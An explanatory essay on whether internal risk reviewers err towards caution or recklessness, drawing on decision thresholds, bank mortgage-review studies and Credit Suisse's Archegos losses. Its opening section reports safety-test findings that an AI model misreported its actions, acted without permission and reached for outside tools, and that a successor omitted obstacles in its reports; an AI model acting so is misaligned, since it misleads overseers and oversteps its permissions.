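# Are internal risk and safety reviewers too cautious or not cautious enough?

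## What it means for a reviewer to be too cautious

Banks, hospitals, universities and AI developers all have a review function, meaning people who judge the risk of their colleagues' projects and can question, delay or stop them. In a bank, these reviewers work in the risk and compliance departments. In a university, they sit on an institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. In an AI company, they test new models and advise on whether to release them. Some critics think reviewers mostly add delay and refusals, while others think they give way too easily to colleagues who want to go ahead.

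OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes two failings. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a valuable model. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, above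 all in handling tasks without human help. False reports also do the most damage in that kind of work, because nobody is watching.

If OpenAI had released the model and it had wrecked customers' files while reporting that all was well, that would have been a missed hazard, meaning a harmful project that review let through. If the model's failings would at most have irritated users, the cancellation was a needless refusal, meaning that review stopped a sound project, or delayed it without making it safer.

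What happened next does not show which it was. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In the company's safety summary, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned" and interpreted the similar scores as a decline, because such tests probably become more misleading as models improve. On that view, OpenAI's standard for release is too low. Someone who favours less caution could point out that OpenAI cancelled one model in September partly because it reported its work badly, then released another with its own reporting problem seven weeks later, and ask what the delay achieved.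 The summary's results do not settle this, because they compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra and not with the cancelled model. Neither criticism includes an estimate of how much caution would have been right.

### Where the line should fall

Let H be the cost of releasing a harmful project, and B the cost of stopping a sound one (lost sales, say, and lost usefulness to customers). Let p be the probability that the project is harmful. Releasing it has an expected cost of p × H. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because with probability 1 − p the reviewer has stopped something sound. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

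p × H > (1 − p) × B,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which a reviewer says no. If H is 19 times B, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. With B set at 1 and H at 19, the expected losses are as follows.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
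| 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | Release |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.96 | Release |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either |
| 6% | 1.14 | 0.94 | Refuse |
| 20% | 3.80 | 0.80 | Refuse |

A reviewer is too cautious if their threshold is lower than is justified by how bad the two errors are, and not cautious enough if it is higher. So two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to release it, because they put different values on H and B. We can also use the formula to infer the ratio of H to B from a reviewer's threshold. A reviewer with a threshold of 1% is acting as if a harmful release were 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, and one with a threshold of 20% is acting as if it were 4 times as bad. A manager who would never sign off on a figure for H may still see that a ratio of 4 to 1 is absurdly low for software with access to customers' bank accounts.

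The formula comes from medicine, where the question is whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the derivation. Treatment takes the place of refusal, and disease takes the place of a harmful project. (Their letters are swapped: their H is the harm of treating a healthy person, which corresponds to B here.)

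Reviewers, like doctors, can often ask for a test before they decide. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) set two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two. Similarly, when a reviewer says "not yet", another month of testing makes sense if the result could change the decision and the wait would do less harm than the mistake it might prevent. More testing probably doesn't make sense for a project whose risk everyone puts at one in a thousand.

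When calculating the risk of a release, a reviewer can easily make a mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues call double counting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and a 50% chance that the flaw, if present, leads to an accident that does 38 units of damage. The expected damage from release is 10% × 50% × 38, or 1.9. A reviewer can reach that figure by taking p as the chance of the flaw (10%) and H as the average damage from a flawed model (19), or by taking p as the chance of an accident (5%) and H as the full damage it does (38). A reviewer who takes 5% from one method and 19 from the other counts the 50% twice and gets 0.95, half the correct figure.

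Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have made little use of the formula, because its thresholds looked implausibly different from those seen in practice. They offer several possible reasons, including that people do not simply minimise expected cost and that they weigh harms and benefits by their own values. The formula is better treated as a standard for judging reviewers than as a description of how they think. It is also unusable at the extremes. If H is a million times B, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new AI model that precisely.

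### Most correct refusals stop something harmless

If a reviewer refuses projects that have at least a 5% chance of being harmful, about 19 out of 20 projects that only just meet that threshold would have done no harm. The reviewer may therefore be right to block 20 such launches even if a product manager correctly points out that 19 would have been fine.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove over-caution either. Two review teams could both estimate risks correctly and refuse any project with more than a 5% risk of harm. If one team receives 80 projects with a 1% risk and 20 with a 40% risk, it refuses 20, of which about 8 would have been harmful. If the other receives 20 projects with a 1% risk and 80 with a 6% risk, it refuses 80, of which about 5 would have been harmful. The second team refuses four times as often, and nearly everything it refuses is harmless, but it is applying the same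 standard to more borderline projects.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding excessive caution. Suppose a team refuses 45 projects with a 60% risk of harm and 45 with a 2% risk. At a 5% threshold, half of its refusals were mistakes. But the high-risk projects raise the average so much that almost a third of everything the team refused would be expected to do harm.

Statisticians who study discrimination know this problem well. In 1993 Becker proposed the outcome test, which looks at how often decisions succeed instead of how often people make them. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank seems to be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) explains that the test is flawed because a group's repayment rate is an average over people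 of different risk, so a bank can apply one threshold to everybody and still appear to have two. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) built a statistical test that estimates the threshold and the spread of risks together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice.

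The harm rate among projects that barely passed review shows whether reviewers are too cautious. Those projects went ahead, so someone can check how they turned out. Suppose the stakes justify approving projects with up to a 5% chance of harm. The reviewers are too cautious if the projects that barely passed cause harm 0.5% of the time, and not cautious enough if they cause harm 15% of the time.

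A dozen borderline releases without harm is weak evidence of whether an AI developer's risk threshold is in the right place or five times too low. If each model has a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that none of the twelve does is 54%, and if each has a 1% chance, it is 89%.

### Three different faults

People often call a reviewer with a poor record "badly calibrated". The phrase lumps together faults that need different remedies.

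One way a reviewer can be too cautious is by overestimating risks. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as predicted, so that those given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A reviewer who doubles every risk will estimate a project's 3% risk at 6% and reject it, even if the threshold for rejection is correctly set at 5%.

A reviewer can also estimate probabilities accurately but set the threshold too low, for instance at 2.5% when it should be 5%. This reviewer makes the same decisions as the one who doubles every risk, because both refuse any project whose true risk is above 2.5%. To distinguish them, the organisation needs the probabilities that each reviewer wrote down before deciding, not just a list of approvals and refusals. The one who doubles risks needs feedback on past forecasts, while the other needs to discuss with management what H and B are.

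A reviewer may also be unable to tell safe projects from unsafe ones. If 5% of projects are harmful, a reviewer who gives every project a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, but the estimates don't help anyone decide which projects to refuse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 projects are harmful, with a loss of 19 for each missed hazard and 1 for each needless refusal, as before. Approving every project and refusing every project both give a total loss of 950. A sharp reviewer who refuses 100 projects and catches 45 of the harmful ones leaves 5 missed hazards and 55 needless refusals, for a total loss of 150. A weak reviewer who also refuses 100 but catches only 15 leaves 35 missed hazards and 85 needless refusals, for a total loss of 750.

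A reviewer who is bad at telling safe projects from dangerous ones will seem reckless to people who count accidents and obstructive to people who count blocked projects. Both complaints are fair. Making the reviewer stricter or more lenient would only trade one kind of error for the other, whereas better tests or more expertise would reduce both. Asking whether reviewers are too cautious or not cautious enough wrongly assumes that they err in only one direction at a time.

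### Refused projects leave no outcome

A needless refusal leaves much less evidence than a missed hazard. When a reviewer misses a hazard, usually someone gets hurt or loses money, journalists write about it, and investigators find the form with the reviewer's signature. But nobody can observe what would have happened if a refused project had gone ahead. This is called the problem of unseen outcomes. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did not go to customers in October 2026, so nobody knows how it would have helped or harmed them. The later discussion of AI developers covers some partial solutions, which an organisation has to set up deliberately.

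Reviewers hear about the hazards they miss but almost never about their needless refusals. If a missed hazard could end a reviewer's career and a needless refusal leads only to an awkward meeting, the reviewer's private ratio of H to B might be 99 to 1 where the organisation's is 19 to 1. Even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor timid would then have a private threshold of 1%, a fifth of what it should be.

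Reviewers also face pressure to approve projects, so they may not be over-cautious in general. People whose projects are stopped know about it and complain, and they may also bring in the revenue and be friendly with the chief executive. Some missed hazards are nearly as hard to see as needless refusals, because the harm is slow, falls on outsiders, or has too many causes for anyone to trace it to one approval. Whether reviewers end up too cautious or not cautious enough probably depends on who they answer to.

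### The three lines

Many organisations settle that question with a scheme called the three lines. The first line is the business, which runs its products and owns the risks they create. The second is a risk or compliance department, which advises the business and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the other two and reports to the board. The scheme developed in banking and internal audit, but its exact origin is unclear. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) traces a similar approach to the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, in 1999. He thinks the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by Britain's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. Regulators began to recommend the scheme after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal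 Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version, and its latest revision, from July 2026, keeps the core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

The Three Lines Model used to be called "three lines of defense". The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" because, it said, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. According to Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model*, critics had complained for years that the word "defense" led people to concentrate on reducing risk when they should also have been helping the company take the right risks. That is a complaint about over-caution, but most of the criticisms that Schuett collects suggest reviewers are not cautious enough. Second-line staff can work too closely with the people who make the profits and pick up their appetite for risk.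 They often lack the expertise to challenge the business, and they may see only what the business chooses to show them. Critics also worry that when several people share responsibility, none of them will take it.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it helps organisations keep risk at an acceptable level. The closest research covered only internal audit. It included a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but perceived risk is a subjective measure. Researchers cannot easily run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and companies apply the model in such different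 ways that comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Evidence is easier to get from a single kind of decision that an organisation makes repeatedly, such as whether to grant a mortgage.

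## Mortgage approvals at a European bank

Banks make thousands of similar mortgage decisions and find out within a few years which borrowers stopped paying. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. Only some needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank changed which ones partway through, so Berg could estimate what difference the reviewers made.

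The bank's loan officers dealt with customers, entered their details into a computer system, and earned more if they lent more. Risk managers, the bank's second line, earned a fixed salary. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and judged each case from electronic documents and from emails and calls with the loan officer. They usually decided within a day or two. When too many loans went bad, people at the bank blamed risk management rather than the loan officers, which gave risk managers a good reason to refuse applications. But an implicit commitment to accept a certain share limited how many they refused, and they accepted about 80%.

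Whether an application needed a risk manager's approval depended on two numbers. One was the applicant's rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), which the system calculated from facts such as income and existing debts. The other was the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). Until April 2009, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than 100% of the home's value, which were possible because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees. From May 2009, they also reviewed applicants with ratings of 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow 90–100% of the value, and those with a rating of 8 who wanted to borrow 72–90%. The system automatically rejected anyone rated 9 or worse. Over the whole period, 8,512 applications (11%) needed a risk manager's approval.

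In Berg's examples, the risk managers refused an applicant whose file counted rental income twice and didn't deduct the cost of utilities and heating. They also refused a 45-year-old couple with no savings and two expensive car loans, who wanted an old house and hadn't budgeted for the repairs it needed. But they approved €500,000 for a 30-year-old couple who looked risky on paper, with no savings and fixed-term jobs, after asking for their CVs and seeing top grades from top universities.

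### How much review reduced defaults

The bank sent its riskier applications to risk managers, so the loans they reviewed would probably have defaulted more often than other loans even without review. Within two years, 3.18% of the loans they approved had defaulted, compared with 2.81% of loans that skipped review, but this difference doesn't show whether review helped. (A loan counts as in default if the borrower is 90 days behind or unlikely to pay.) Comparing loans before and after May 2009 doesn't show it either, because the economy improved and defaults fell even among loans that no risk manager reviewed.

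Difference-in-differences avoids this problem by comparing the change in one group with the change in another. Among people borrowing 90–100% of the home's value, those with a rating of 5 never needed review, while those with a rating of 6 needed it from May 2009. The default rate for rating 5 fell from 9.36% to 4.36%. If the rate for rating 6 had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 14.15% to about 6.6%, but it fell to 2.54%. Berg's full calculation uses all 31,603 loans the bank granted and gives an odds ratio of 0.41, meaning that review cut the odds of default to 41% of what they would have been. For rare events, odds and probabilities are nearly the same. The two groups' default rates had moved in parallel before the change, and the gap opened suddenly in May 2009, which makes a gradual economic cause less likely.

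Berg's other method, regression discontinuity, compares loans just above and below a cutoff. Applicants rated 5 and 6 are similar, but a risk manager reviews only those rated 6. Default rates should be a little higher for rating 6, but after May 2009 they were lower. Berg fitted a trend on each side of the cutoff and measured the jump between them, which gave an odds ratio of 0.34. That is a fall of about 2.8 percentage points from the 4.36% default rate for rating 5. The main estimate uses only two rating grades on each side, so the trends are rough, but narrower and wider ranges gave odds ratios of 0.23 and 0.33.

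This comparison would be misleading if loan officers had moved risky applicants from a 6 to a 5 to avoid review, because that would have made the unreviewed loans look worse and the risk managers look more effective. Berg could check for this because the system kept what loan officers first entered. Using those first entries reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9 and made it less certain, so it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

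The detailed figures come from the 2014 working paper. The published version, Berg (2015), *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, uses the same two methods and again finds that review cut defaults by more than half. However, its abstract suggests only that having two agents "can help" a bank choose its borrowers, whereas the working paper emphasised the "crucial importance" of risk management.

### Whether the refusals were right

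A bank that refused everyone would have no defaults, so a lower default rate doesn't show that the risk managers made good decisions. We also need to know how the refused loans would have turned out. Nobody observed that, but we can roughly estimate it from the loans that went ahead.

Suppose that 100 loans would produce 5 defaults without review, which is about the rate Berg assumes for loans near the cutoff. If risk managers accept 80 loans and 2.5% of those default, the accepted loans produce 2 defaults. The other 3 would have come from the 20 refused loans, a default rate of 15%. If risk managers instead refuse a third of the loans and 2.5% of the accepted ones still default, the accepted loans produce about 1.7 defaults and the refused ones would have produced about 3.3, a rate of 10%.

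The working paper mixes up these two cases. Berg notes that 28% of applications needing approval ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others, and so treats a third as refused. He calculates from this that refused loans default at twice the average rate, which would be 10%, but then gives the figure as 15%. The 15% figure is correct if risk managers refused a fifth, as an approval rate of 80% implies. A fifth is probably the better estimate, because the gap also includes applicants who took another bank's offer or gave up.

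Berg turns a 15% default rate over two years into 7.5% a year and compares it with the bank's profit margin of roughly 1% a year. This comparison makes the refused loans look worse than they were, because a bank can sell the home when a borrower defaults and so doesn't lose the whole loan. This bank expected to recover 69% on loans of the kind sent to review, so a default would cost it about 31% of the loan.

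| Share refused | Defaults among refused loans over two years | Defaults per year | Expected loss per year | Margin per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 10% | 5% | 1.55% | about 1% |
| A fifth | 15% | 7.5% | 2.33% | about 1% |

On either assumption, the average refused loan would have lost money, though much less than a comparison of 7.5% with 1% suggests. Review also looks worthwhile overall. On €100 million of these loans, it would raise the bank's yearly earnings after expected losses from about €225,000 to about €410,000 if risk managers refused a third, or €490,000 if they refused a fifth. These figures leave out the risk managers' pay. Most refused applicants would still have kept up their payments for at least two years.

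However, these figures describe only the average refused loan. With a margin of 1% and a loss of 31% on each default, the bank breaks even on a loan with a 6.5% chance of default over two years, so its threshold for refusing loans should be roughly there. Some of the refused loans may have been safer than that, even if their average chance of default was 10% or 15%. Berg doesn't report the risk managers' estimate of each loan's chance of default or how the loans they barely approved turned out, so the study can't show whether their threshold was too low.

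The calculation also counts only the bank's money. A family that would have repaid but couldn't buy its home loses out too, so a threshold that is right for the bank's profits may be too strict once applicants' losses are included.

### Why review might work

Berg tested three ideas about what happens when a bank adds a reviewer. The most favourable comes from *Advocates*, in which Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that an organisation can make better decisions by giving two people opposing goals and letting them compete. Courts do this with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the Catholic Church did it by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. In a bank, someone paid by loan volume is unlikely to point out problems with a loan, so someone else needs a reason to.

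A more pessimistic idea is that people try less hard when someone checks their work. In an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), one player could impose a minimum level of performance before another chose how much to do. Most of the second players did less when the first imposed a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust. If loan officers react the same way, they may collect information less carefully when they know a risk manager will look at the file.

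The third idea is that statistical models usually predict better than experts. If so, a risk manager who second-guesses a good credit rating will make decisions worse.

The fall in defaults fits the first idea best. It rules out hidden costs large enough to cancel the benefits of review, though smaller ones may exist. It is limited evidence about models versus experts, because loan officers with a bonus at stake, rather than the rating alone, decided the unreviewed loans. The risk manager improved on the decisions those officers made with the rating, but a better model might have done as well.

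Berg also considered whether review helped because risk managers were more experienced than loan officers, or because loan officers went easy on existing customers. Review should then have helped most with applications handled by inexperienced loan officers or made by existing customers, and Berg found no sign of either. But these tests were weak, and the estimate for experience is so imprecise that the effect of review could have been twice as large for one group of loan officers as for the other.

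It matters a lot whether defaults fell because risk managers refused bad loans or because loan officers behaved differently. In slides for a May 2014 talk, Berg pointed out that the Church rarely rejected candidates for sainthood, because the presence of a devil's advocate was enough to make people behave, and suggested that risk management works in a similar way. A loan officer who expects someone to read the file may check the rental income properly, or may not submit a hopeless application.

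The numbers give some support to this view. If refusals alone explained the lower default rate, risk managers must have identified three of every five future defaulters while turning down only a fifth of applications. They would have done so without meeting the applicants, among people with similar ratings. That is possible, but it would take impressive judgment.

Changed behaviour would make review more valuable but the refusals less so. If changed behaviour accounts for half of the improvement, 3.75% of the loans reaching risk managers would have defaulted instead of 5%. If the risk managers refused a fifth, the refused loans would have defaulted at 8.75% over two years and lost about 1.4% a year, still more than the margin. If they refused a third, the default rate would have been 6.25% and the annual loss 0.97%, so the average refusal would have gained the bank nothing. A manager who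 looked only at the refused files might conclude that the reviewers were useless and abolish them, and the quality of applications would then fall.

### How loan officers get around controls

Reviewers can also change behaviour for the worse. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank where a computer made the decision. Loan officers couldn't overrule it, but they could change what they had entered and try again. One customer who wanted to borrow €4,000 had a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The application failed because it was rated 12 and the cutoff was 11. The loan officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the loan passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, so he or she went back to €10,000 and booked the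 loan.

When the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the repeated attempts shifted to the new cutoff. Some of them could have been honest corrections, but among loans that only just passed the new cutoff, 10.11% of those that took more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.83% of the others. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives behind this manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

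No reviewer looked at these loans individually before the bank granted them, so the study mainly shows the risk of replacing reviewers with a fixed rule. A reviewer who asked why the debts had fallen by €13,000 in an afternoon could have stopped the loan.

A study of small-business lending is less favorable to reviewers. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings from six Swiss banks. Loan officers proposed the ratings, and about three-quarters needed approval from a credit officer, whose job was much like that of Berg's risk managers. Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew that someone would check them, raising about one in five by a grade.

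The credit officers expected this, but they corrected only about one in eight inflated ratings. They were more likely to notice when a loan officer openly overrode the computer's rating than when the officer gave flattering answers to questions about things like the quality of a firm's management. Experienced loan officers relied more on the flattering answers.

At the two banks with data on defaults, firms that loan officers had rated higher than the figures alone justified were less likely to default, so the officers' judgments were informative even though they exaggerated. The credit officers' corrections did not predict default, so Brown and colleagues found no sign that review made the ratings more accurate. With only 161 defaults, they could have missed a modest benefit.

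The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Berg measured whether loans went bad less often, while Brown and colleagues measured whether ratings became more accurate. A mortgage decision also depends largely on facts a reviewer can check in documents, such as income, debts and the price of the house. A small firm's rating depends more on what the loan officer has seen of its owner, so a reviewer in another office who lowers it may be guessing. This suggests that review works best where reviewers can check the facts themselves instead of relying on the person seeking approval.

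### Other ways to fix the problem

In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a response to Berg's paper at a conference in Chicago, DeYoung asked why banks don't just pay loan officers differently. One possible answer, DeYoung suggested, is that lending to households is a sales business, so it may be efficient to pay some people to sell and others to weed out the mistakes.

In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) found that when a bank began rewarding some of its loan officers for bringing in business, those officers made 31% more loans, but the default rate rose by 24%. Better pay schemes can help. In an experiment with commercial loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) found in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* that strong rewards for performance led to more careful screening and more profitable lending. The effect was weaker when the officers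 had to wait for the money, which is a problem for mortgages because borrowers can take years to default. Neither study compared better pay schemes with adding a second reviewer at the same bank, so it isn't clear which is better value.

DeYoung also asked how the new rule affected the bank's earnings, growth, mix of loans, and the number of loan officers who quit. Berg doesn't report any of these. A bank could halve its defaults and still be worse off if its best salespeople left for a competitor with fewer checks.

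DeYoung also worried about timing, because the bank extended review during the 2009 downturn and not in the boom before it, perhaps because review wasn't worth the cost when few borrowers defaulted. The earlier arithmetic supports this concern. If default rates were half as high, the average refused loan would lose between 0.8% and 1.2% a year, against a margin of about 1%. Risk managers who made the same decisions would then be refusing loans that roughly broke even, and the least risky would have been profitable.

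## Risk departments at large banks before and after 2008

Berg's risk managers judged one mortgage at a time. But a bank can approve each loan sensibly and still fail if thousands of its loans and securities lose value together. Large banks have a central risk department, usually led by a chief risk officer, to watch for this. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many policymakers and economists concluded that these departments had failed, either because they hadn't seen the danger or because they had no power to stop it.

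### An index of risk departments' strength

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with stronger risk departments came through the crisis better. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. From annual filings for 1994–2009, they collected six facts about each bank in each year:

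- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
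- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year.

They combined these facts into a Risk Management Index using principal component analysis, which sets the weights so that scores differ as much as possible between banks. Facts that tend to occur together get the most weight, so the researchers didn't have to decide how much each one mattered.

Average scores for 2005 and 2006 ranged from 0.14 at Corus Bankshares, whose bank failed in 2009, to 1.27 at Wells Fargo. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48, below the average of about 0.67. But Wachovia scored above average, at 0.83, and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

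The pay figures are rough because banks had to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of cases. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the chief risk officer earned just less than the fifth-highest-paid executive.

### How the banks performed

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. The table gives the differences associated with a one standard deviation increase in the index, after controlling for bank size, profitability and other features.

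| Outcome | Crisis years, 2007–2008 | 1995–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | 10.6% lower | 5.4% to 13.2% lower |
| Bad loans | Lower by about 0.5% of assets | Not tested |
| Profit as a share of assets | 89% higher | 16% higher |
| Yearly share return | About 9 percentage points higher | No clear link outside the crisis years |

The 89% looks very large because average profits were so low in the crisis, but it amounts to about 0.5% of assets. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the crisis-year figures, which compare different banks over only two years. Over the longer period, the effect on tail risk is modest. The average fall on the worst days shrinks from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

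The evidence for strong risk departments would be more convincing if they had also kept banks out of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis. An earlier draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010), which covered 74 banks, reported that they had. In the later version, the link is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the disproportionately large holdings of these securities at the very largest banks. So banks with high scores did better, but we don't know which dangers their risk departments helped them avoid.

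### Do strong risk departments cause lower risk?

Cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and take fewer risks, in which case the risk officers might make no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks whose shares fell most during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments over the following decade than other banks of similar size. If banks learned from losses, these banks should have strengthened their risk departments the most, so a bank's attitude to risk seems hard to change.

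The bias could also be in the opposite direction, hiding some of a strong risk officer's effect, because a bank that plans to take big risks has more reason to hire one.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture between banks. When Ellul and Yerramilli did this, the link with tail risk got stronger (the 13.2% in the table). But the comparison can still mislead if a bank's attitude to risk changes, for instance if a nervous board sells risky businesses and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

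To get around that, Ellul and Yerramilli needed something that affected a bank's risk only through its risk department. They used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. Banks whose peers had strengthened theirs more had stronger departments in later years and lower tail risk, though the tail-risk results are significant only at the 10% level. The method has a weakness, because a 1999 law let banks expand into businesses such as securities and insurance. Ellul and Yerramilli think the law was one reason banks strengthened their risk departments, but if banks of some sizes expanded more than others, it could also have changed their risk directly.

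Ellul and Yerramilli also tried a method that uses each bank's own history to separate cause from effect. The resulting estimate implies that a one standard deviation increase in the index cuts tail risk by more than half, which is hard to believe. They took reassurance from the standard check on the method, which gave a p-value of 1.000, but a value that high often means the model has too many variables for the check to detect a problem.

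They think both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to tell apart, which seems right. Strong risk departments probably reduce the chance of large losses, but the size of the effect is unknown.

It is also unclear which part of the index matters. In the crisis years, fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid chief risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither part had a clear effect on its own. Promoting the chief risk officer may therefore achieve little if the board isn't paying attention.

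### After the Dodd–Frank Act

In 1994, 40% of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which set tougher rules for large banks. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank Act* (Degl’Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023) examines whether the act made complex banks safer. Complex banks have features such as risky non-bank businesses and extensive dealings between their own subsidiaries. The study compares complex and simpler bank holding companies between 2001 and 2016, covering 60 companies with more than $10 billion in assets.

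After the Act, non-performing loans (roughly, those whose borrowers have stopped paying) rose at complex banks by 0.48 percentage points relative to simpler ones, or 39% of the sample average. Complex banks' scores on the Risk Management Index also fell relative to those of simpler banks, so Degl'Innocenti and colleagues suggest weaker risk departments as one possible reason. The other possible reasons they give are that complex banks moved into riskier lending, attached fewer conditions to corporate loans, and kept a smaller share of a loan when they led a group of lenders, which gave them less reason to monitor the borrower.

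This is weak evidence about risk departments, because it shows only that loans got worse and relative scores fell at the same kind of bank. The Act also required large listed banks to have a board risk committee, so simpler banks may have caught up without complex ones getting worse. Some earlier studies that Degl'Innocenti and colleagues review found that banks' risk fell after the Act.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

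An index of titles, pay and meetings can't measure whether anyone listens to the risk department. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who couldn't restrain senior managers despite trying to alert them to the dangers of subprime loans. Credit Suisse is a much better documented example.

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, couldn't pay what it owed. The bank had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. A committee of its directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews.

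Archegos bet on shares through contracts called swaps. The bank paid Archegos any gain on a share, while Archegos paid the bank for any loss, plus interest. The bank usually bought the shares itself, so price changes didn't matter to it as long as Archegos could pay. If Archegos couldn't, the bank's protection was a deposit called initial margin. In 2019 Archegos said that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut the deposit from an average of 20% of a new position to 7.5%. This looked reasonable because Archegos's bets on falling prices offset its bets on rising ones at the time. But the deposit was fixed in dollars, so if a position doubled in value, the deposit fell from 7.5% of the position to 3.75%. During 2020 Archegos switched to betting mainly on rising prices, with large stakes in a few companies, and by September its average deposit on swaps was 5.9%.

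Two teams at Credit Suisse monitored the risk from its client Archegos. The first was part of the business (the first line). It dealt with Archegos and set the deposits Archegos had to post. From 2020 its head was a former salesman who had handled the Archegos account. The second team, Credit Risk Management, was independent of the business (the second line). It rated clients and set limits on how much the bank could lose if they defaulted. But traders didn't check those limits before they traded, and Credit Risk Management had to ask the business for details of individual positions.

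The credit risk team saw the problem early. In July 2020 the bank stood to lose $828 million on Archegos in a severe market crash, against a limit of $250 million. In August the team insisted that Archegos couldn't add to its bets without posting larger deposits. The business proposed measuring the risk against a milder crash, and the team agreed. Even by that measure, the potential loss was nearly twice the limit, and Archegos kept adding to its bets.

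In early September, the analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that everyone he trusted "to have a backbone" on the business's risk team had left. Later that month, the credit risk team took Archegos to a new committee of senior managers, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another fund. The committee set no deadline for fixing the problem and didn't discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

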